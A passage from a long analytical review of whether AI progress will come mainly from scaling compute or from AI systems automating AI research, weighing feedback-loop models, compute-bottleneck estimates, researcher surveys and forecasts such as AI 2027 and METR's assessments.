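With Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, a response of 9% would be enough. But that estimate fits poorly with a third term of 6.5. If methods improved tenfold a year and compute grew fivefold, scores should have risen by about 25 points a year, whereas the best reasoning models have gained about 14. A threefold improvement in methods would imply about 18 points, which is closer. So the more optimistic rows of the table probably need a lower third term, which would raise the threshold again.

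### The case that feedback can beat diminishing returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that AI systems can already do everything human AI researchers do. A company could then run orders of magnitude more of these systems than there are leading human researchers. Each gain in software efficiency would let the same chips run more of them, so the research workforce would grow as the software improved.

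Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to train or run a model of a given ability halves about every six months. This is a compromise between roughly eight months for training and four months for running models. The training figure leaves out improvements made after pretraining, while the figure for running models includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They find that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. For example, if efficiency quadruples each year while the number of researchers triples, the return to research is ln 4 / ln 3, or about 1.3. When the return is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce produces more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates.

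This doesn't contradict the finding that today's loop is too weak, because current AI systems are still far from doing all the research. A more serious problem is that the calculation measures research effort only by the number of researchers. Those researchers also had rapidly growing compute for their experiments, which may have produced some of the progress credited to them.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also models the period before full automation, but separates two kinds of progress that simpler models merge. AI systems can gain the ability to do more research tasks, or become cheaper to run on tasks they can already do. If the two were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

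In Tadepalli's model, self-sustaining acceleration requires AI systems to become cheaper to run and able to do more tasks, both quickly enough. If they only become cheaper, the tasks that people still have to do eventually limit research. Under his estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, AI systems that cost nothing to run would raise research output at most 5.9-fold if they could do half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if they could do 90%. If AI systems become able to do more tasks without becoming cheaper, the same compute has to be divided among more tasks.

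Acceleration sustains itself only if progress in ability and progress in efficiency each score above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for ability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. That figure is for whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI improves, not whether the loop is strong enough now, and the model leaves out compute for experiments and training. Its more useful result may be how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency progress. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

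### Naam's case that the loop is much too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the current feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face diminishing returns. He calls his calibration tentative and notes that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

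Cunningham and colleagues' model also gives a gap of the same size when it is based on spending rather than on researchers' estimates of how much AI helps. Older estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth as much to a company as 15–30% more copies of its AI system. If the company spends efficiently, its research effort should rise by that percentage multiplied by the share of its research budget that goes to running AI systems. If that share is 10%, research effort rises by only 1.5–3% per point, and the loop's strength is between 0.1 and 0.2.

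However, the 10% is only an example, because companies don't publish the real share. The real share has probably grown quickly, since OpenAI reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. It would have to exceed half the research budget to meet the condition, even using the higher estimate of what a point is worth. Those estimates combine two studies of older models on different tasks, so this method isn't clearly better than relying on a staff survey.

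Naam (2026) recounts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This is Naam's strongest evidence that extra AI use produces little extra research. At that rate, ten times the tokens would bring only about 25% more experiments. The comparison doesn't show whether the experiments became larger or better chosen, so it may understate the benefit. Naam also argues that running more agents in parallel speeds up work but does much less to help them solve harder problems. Similarly, the progress of METR's agents in the NanoGPT speedrun levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on each run.

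Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, draws the opposite conclusion from AI's recent successes in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI companies mostly want a training method that works, a goal that rewards persistence and combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

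The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as making faster progress, so he disagrees with people who read that figure as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, leaving them the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. The pace of research would then still depend on people, even if AI did every listed task.

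Patel's comparison with mathematics also leaves out how much compute it takes to test an idea. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, but finding out whether a training method works can take a large training run. So even if AI systems produce plenty of good ideas, they may not have enough compute to test them.

### Whether experiments need more compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1 between research labor and compute, AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips by designing better experiments and testing ideas in smaller runs. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute for experiments eventually limits research, however many AI researchers there are.

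Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research compute and labor can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. This suggests that compute and labor replace each other easily.

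In a version where researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without additional large experiments.

The estimates disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment at the size of the largest training runs rose. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest runs grow a thousandfold, an experiment at that size costs 100 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout this period. If the input they were buying is compute, they moved towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. If the input is large experiments, they spent more on it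 even as it became more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

The data aren't good enough to show which description is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it is constant, but any change over time would distort the results. The assumption matters most in the large-experiment version, because it makes the number of possible large experiments constant. The same training figures also appear on both sides of that version's equation, so its very close fit to the data is weak evidence.

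Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of compute would slow progress, but they argue that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. This is true of an experiment that only has to reach last year's level of ability, but not of one that has to match the best current model, because that model also improves with better algorithms. With a fixed number of chips, a company could run the same number of full-size experiments each year no matter how efficient its methods became.

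Much therefore depends on how often researchers need experiments of that size. Some evidence suggests that they often do not. Many of the pretraining innovations that Barnett catalogued needed little compute, and in the TasteVal tests Claude Opus 5.5 needed less compute than the experts did. But those tests used tiny experiments, and methods like the transformer show most of their advantage in large runs.

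*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence on compute mixed. It concludes that software alone could not produce acceleration if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. It still says that the productivity gains from newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### Temporary spurts

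Meeting the condition once wouldn't guarantee that progress kept accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce growth spurts that fade. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on the improved step can save at most another 0.5 units. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, chip code that runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed can at most become twice as fast.

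AI will probably help most with improvements that are quick to test, such as changes to the code for running models, and least with those that take a long training run to test, such as new architectures. A spurt of faster progress would then last until the improvements that are slow to test limited the overall pace.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a similar threshold using a number like the reproduction number in epidemiology, which is how many people each infected person infects. If research is fast and the number is 1.2, a small extra gain becomes about 2.5 times as large after five generations of models. If the number is 0.8, only a third of the gain remains. As a line of research runs out of easy improvements, the number can fall back below 1 until someone finds a new approach.

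Burtsev also shows that plenty of compute or human effort can produce fast progress without self-sustaining feedback. Self-sustaining feedback can also start slowly. With a number of 1.2 and six months between generations, an extra gain would take almost two years to double, even with unlimited research speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise finds that the time each loop takes matters a great deal. In his analysis, capability can't approach infinity at a particular date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, though it could still grow faster than exponentially. Long training runs therefore limit the more extreme scenarios, although improvements to scaffolds and chip code can take effect sooner.

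### Narrow and broad capability

The loop only needs AI systems to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from the broad capability that determines how useful AI is in the wider economy. The narrow capability could accelerate without the broad one, because AI systems can practise on coding and optimisation tasks that are scored quickly and automatically, while much other work provides no such feedback.

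A narrow acceleration could still spread if, for instance, AI researchers discovered a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with work where good data are scarce. But a rising score on optimisation tasks wouldn't show that this had happened.

The distinction also affects the calibration, because the ECI may exaggerate how much a better model helps with real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time inside companies with the length predicted from their ECI scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some gap is expected because work inside companies is messier than a benchmark, but one this large suggests that additional ECI points may add less research than the benchmarks imply.

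### Revenue that buys more compute

All these calculations hold compute fixed, but companies intend to increase it. Better AI systems bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Those chips improve the next systems by allowing larger training runs, more experiments and more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the research loop. Progress can then accelerate even if the research loop is too weak to accelerate it alone.

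With the strength of 0.56 from the staff survey, the economic loops would have to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If all of it came through larger training runs, and extra training compute raised ECI scores as much as better algorithms do, each point would have to increase a company's budget by 0.44 / 6.5, or about 7%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best scores rose by about 14 points a year, so revenue grew by about 8% per point.

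That is just enough in theory, but the calculation attributes all the revenue growth to better models, when some of it came from customers finding more uses for the models they had. It also uses the fourfold productivity gain, which is probably too high. Budgets also depend heavily on investors, and chip prices rise if every company tries to buy more at once. Building data centres takes years, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

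If the economic loops are strong, successful automated design would lead to more scaling, because it would make each chip more valuable and bring in money to buy more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a further possibility, in which AI systems automate research on both hardware and software. If they automated both fast enough, the result could in principle be an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

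### What nobody has measured

The models show which quantities matter, but the estimates for several of them are close to guesses. Companies have published almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI systems for their own research. Training compute has been uncertain for most leading models since 2024, which makes recent algorithmic progress hard to estimate. Tadepalli calculates that knowing just the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces self-sustaining acceleration.

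Better figures for past years would not be enough either. Historical growth rates give the return to research only if progress has been steady, so the method becomes unreliable when progress starts to accelerate. The figures also come from a period when people led the research, so they can't show how the return would change if a company had a million AI researchers and the same number of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measure each team's progress. This would directly test whether labour and compute can replace each other, but it would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though their answers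 would be guesses.

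## Forecasts and expert opinion

Surveys and forecasts can draw on knowledge that isn't in published data, including what people see inside AI companies. Most are about how soon AI will reach some level of ability, and few address whether larger models or automated research will get it there.

### Surveys of researchers

AAAI (2025) is the report of a panel set up by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In a widely reported result from its survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. The survey had 475 participants. According to van der Weij, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

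News reports changed the question slightly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it to language models, and TechSpot described it as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The original wording covers every existing approach to AI. It also leaves the role of automated design unclear. Someone who expects no AGI this century could reasonably have answered "unlikely", but so could someone who expects today's AI systems to discover the missing methods, since those would not be current approaches.

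The same survey had one question related to automated design. Of those who answered it, 35% agreed that artificial evolution was a promising route to embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment). Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% chose this one, so the 35% represents about 50 people. Doubt about scaling evidently doesn't imply confidence in evolutionary search, though answers about robots are weak evidence of views on designing language models.

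The panel's reasons for doubt included models' weak long-term planning and their inability to keep learning after training. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour or less. The objection about planning has become considerably weaker since then.

METR (2025) asked more directly about automated research in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a larger forecasting project, defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament or did very well in a later public one. The groups were so small that one or two different participants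 could have changed either median substantially. Still, METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled makes 8% look low.

The best source for the reasons behind such numbers is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves.

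Several answers combined the two views. One professor expected AI to improve itself through "a humongous search" over design choices, given enough compute. A PhD student's answer implied that such a search would miss the most important ideas, because nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field. Participants mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

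The proportions are less informative than the reasons participants gave. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 who took part through personal contacts and recommendations. Most of the others had published on the subject or presented at related workshops. The researchers also defined automation broadly, requiring only that AI systems "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Many people would say AI systems already do that.

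*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of leading models. This is an opinion about what companies should do, and people could hold it whether they expect progress to come from larger models or from automated design.

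### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues produced the most explicit forecast in which the pace of AI progress depends on scale. Their model ties the growth of time horizons to the growth of compute. They applied it to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

If the old trend continued, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2029. With slower compute growth, that would happen in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It would be longer because models reach that reliability later, so more of the progress would come after compute growth has slowed.

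Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start, because it treats experimental compute as the only limit on finding better methods. Their result therefore shows how much a slowdown would matter if extra AI researchers could not make up for missing chips, but it is not evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

Recent data cast doubt on the assumption that time horizons and compute grow in proportion. METR's latest doubling time for horizons is about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that the forecast used, and there is no sign that compute has also started growing twice as fast. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a month of work, or about 166 hours, takes 2.6 more doublings, which at the recent pace would take until about September 2027.

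*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, explained the fast progress in a way that keeps a large role for compute. It attributed the speed to reinforcement learning growing from a small base, and expected the slower trend to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending. The slower trend had not returned by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

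The same post explains why people who emphasise compute often expect AGI either soon or much later. Companies can expand their compute at the present rate for only a few more years. If AGI does not arrive by then, progress would depend on gradual gains in efficiency, and AGI might take many more years.

### The forecast of AI researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that something like this will probably happen on schedule. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human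 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main cause of the change. If progress has roughly doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

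| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

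The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on information from Anthropic, including staff estimates of their own productivity. The full model may be wrong, because it gave a very low probability to something that then happened, and selecting the few runs that match the new evidence does not fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

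The group's dates have also moved a lot. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's forecast for fully automated coding shifted by three to five years between April and December 2025, mostly because the group had changed its model rather than because of new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little. The size of the earlier shifts suggests that the November dates could easily move again.

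Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed reply in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He at first endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks that people have read too much into them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress would be about 1.24 times as fast if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate and nothing else changed. Part of the apparent success of automated research would then come from scale.

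Tadepalli also tests the self-reported productivity gains by working out what they imply. Under the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI systems. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speedup of only about 1.3 times, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

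That comparison probably understates the total effect of AI, because the question counts only the gains since GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. But the gap between 1.3 and 7 shows how much the answer depends on how someone asks the question.

His third argument is that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks in late 2026, even though its automation results look less dramatic than Anthropic's. If automated research were already decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. DeepMind has other advantages that could explain this, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

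Tadepalli separates automating AI research from reaching expert level in all other fields. The second step may require data from fields where feedback is slow, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about it. This distinction seems right, and it means the 2027 forecast is better supported for automating AI research than for AI in general.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

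### Individual positions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Clark is also a co-author of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, along with OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jeff Clune. The paper argues that AI research may be automated before most other work because it takes place almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do their research. The paper tentatively extrapolates that AI systems will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, which is close to Clark's date.

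Ilya Sutskever's view that an age of research is following the age of scaling does not necessarily contradict Clark's expectation of steady progress towards that point. Sutskever was describing a need for new ideas, and did not say that only people could have them. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, he wrote that people had found "a way to turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence", and referred to a "coming intelligence explosion". He evidently expects both compute and self-improving AI to matter.

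The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size, because predicting text teaches a system too little about how the physical world works. Even if he is right, larger language models could still be useful for AI research. His objection counts against automated design only if language models cannot find the kind of architecture he thinks is missing.

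In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and better scaffolds would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. Three of these four are forms of scaling, and none requires AI systems to do the research, though such systems may now be helping with all four.

### What companies' plans show

Companies are backing both larger models and automated AI design. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the leading developers aim to automate AI research while investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Todd also describes automating research as the stated aim of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, writes that these companies are working towards self-improving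 AI while warning of its dangers.

This spending is good evidence that developers do not expect automated design to make compute unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about how much they expect from automated design, because data centres are used for both scaling and research. How a company divides its chips would be more informative. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested that $100,000 of compute spent on AI research might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A company that fully believed this would move chips from customers to its own research. A start-up founder in the same study doubted that companies could afford to do this, since they have to show investors growing revenue.

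Companies and their critics both have reasons to prefer particular answers. Skeptical interviewees said that companies exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. Academics described pressure in the other direction, and one feared that colleagues would treat anyone who discussed an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot". People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell a model, but it campaigns for a slowdown, and short timelines make its case more urgent.

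### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts also did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 32% by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. Forecasters did better on the wider economy,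 where most correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now.

Bold forecasts have also been only partly right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their scenario was still more accurate than most forecasts.

In large surveys, expert forecasts have varied widely from one year to the next and with the wording of the question. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. For automating every occupation, the date in the 2023 survey was 2116, according to AI Impacts. A machine that can do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year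 gap between the two 2023 forecasts comes largely from the wording.

The record of past forecasts is a reason to discount confident predictions of slow progress, but it is hard to tell from it whether progress will come from scaling or automated design. Forecasters mostly predicted scores, dates and revenue. For instance, about half of a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concerned benchmarks related to AI research. A model can beat such a forecast because it had more compute, or because people or an AI system found a better method.

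One older forecast, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), did address the cause of progress. It predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, and that substantial automation of AI research would begin once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have now reached that range, and METR's findings at Anthropic fit the prediction about automation. The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared.
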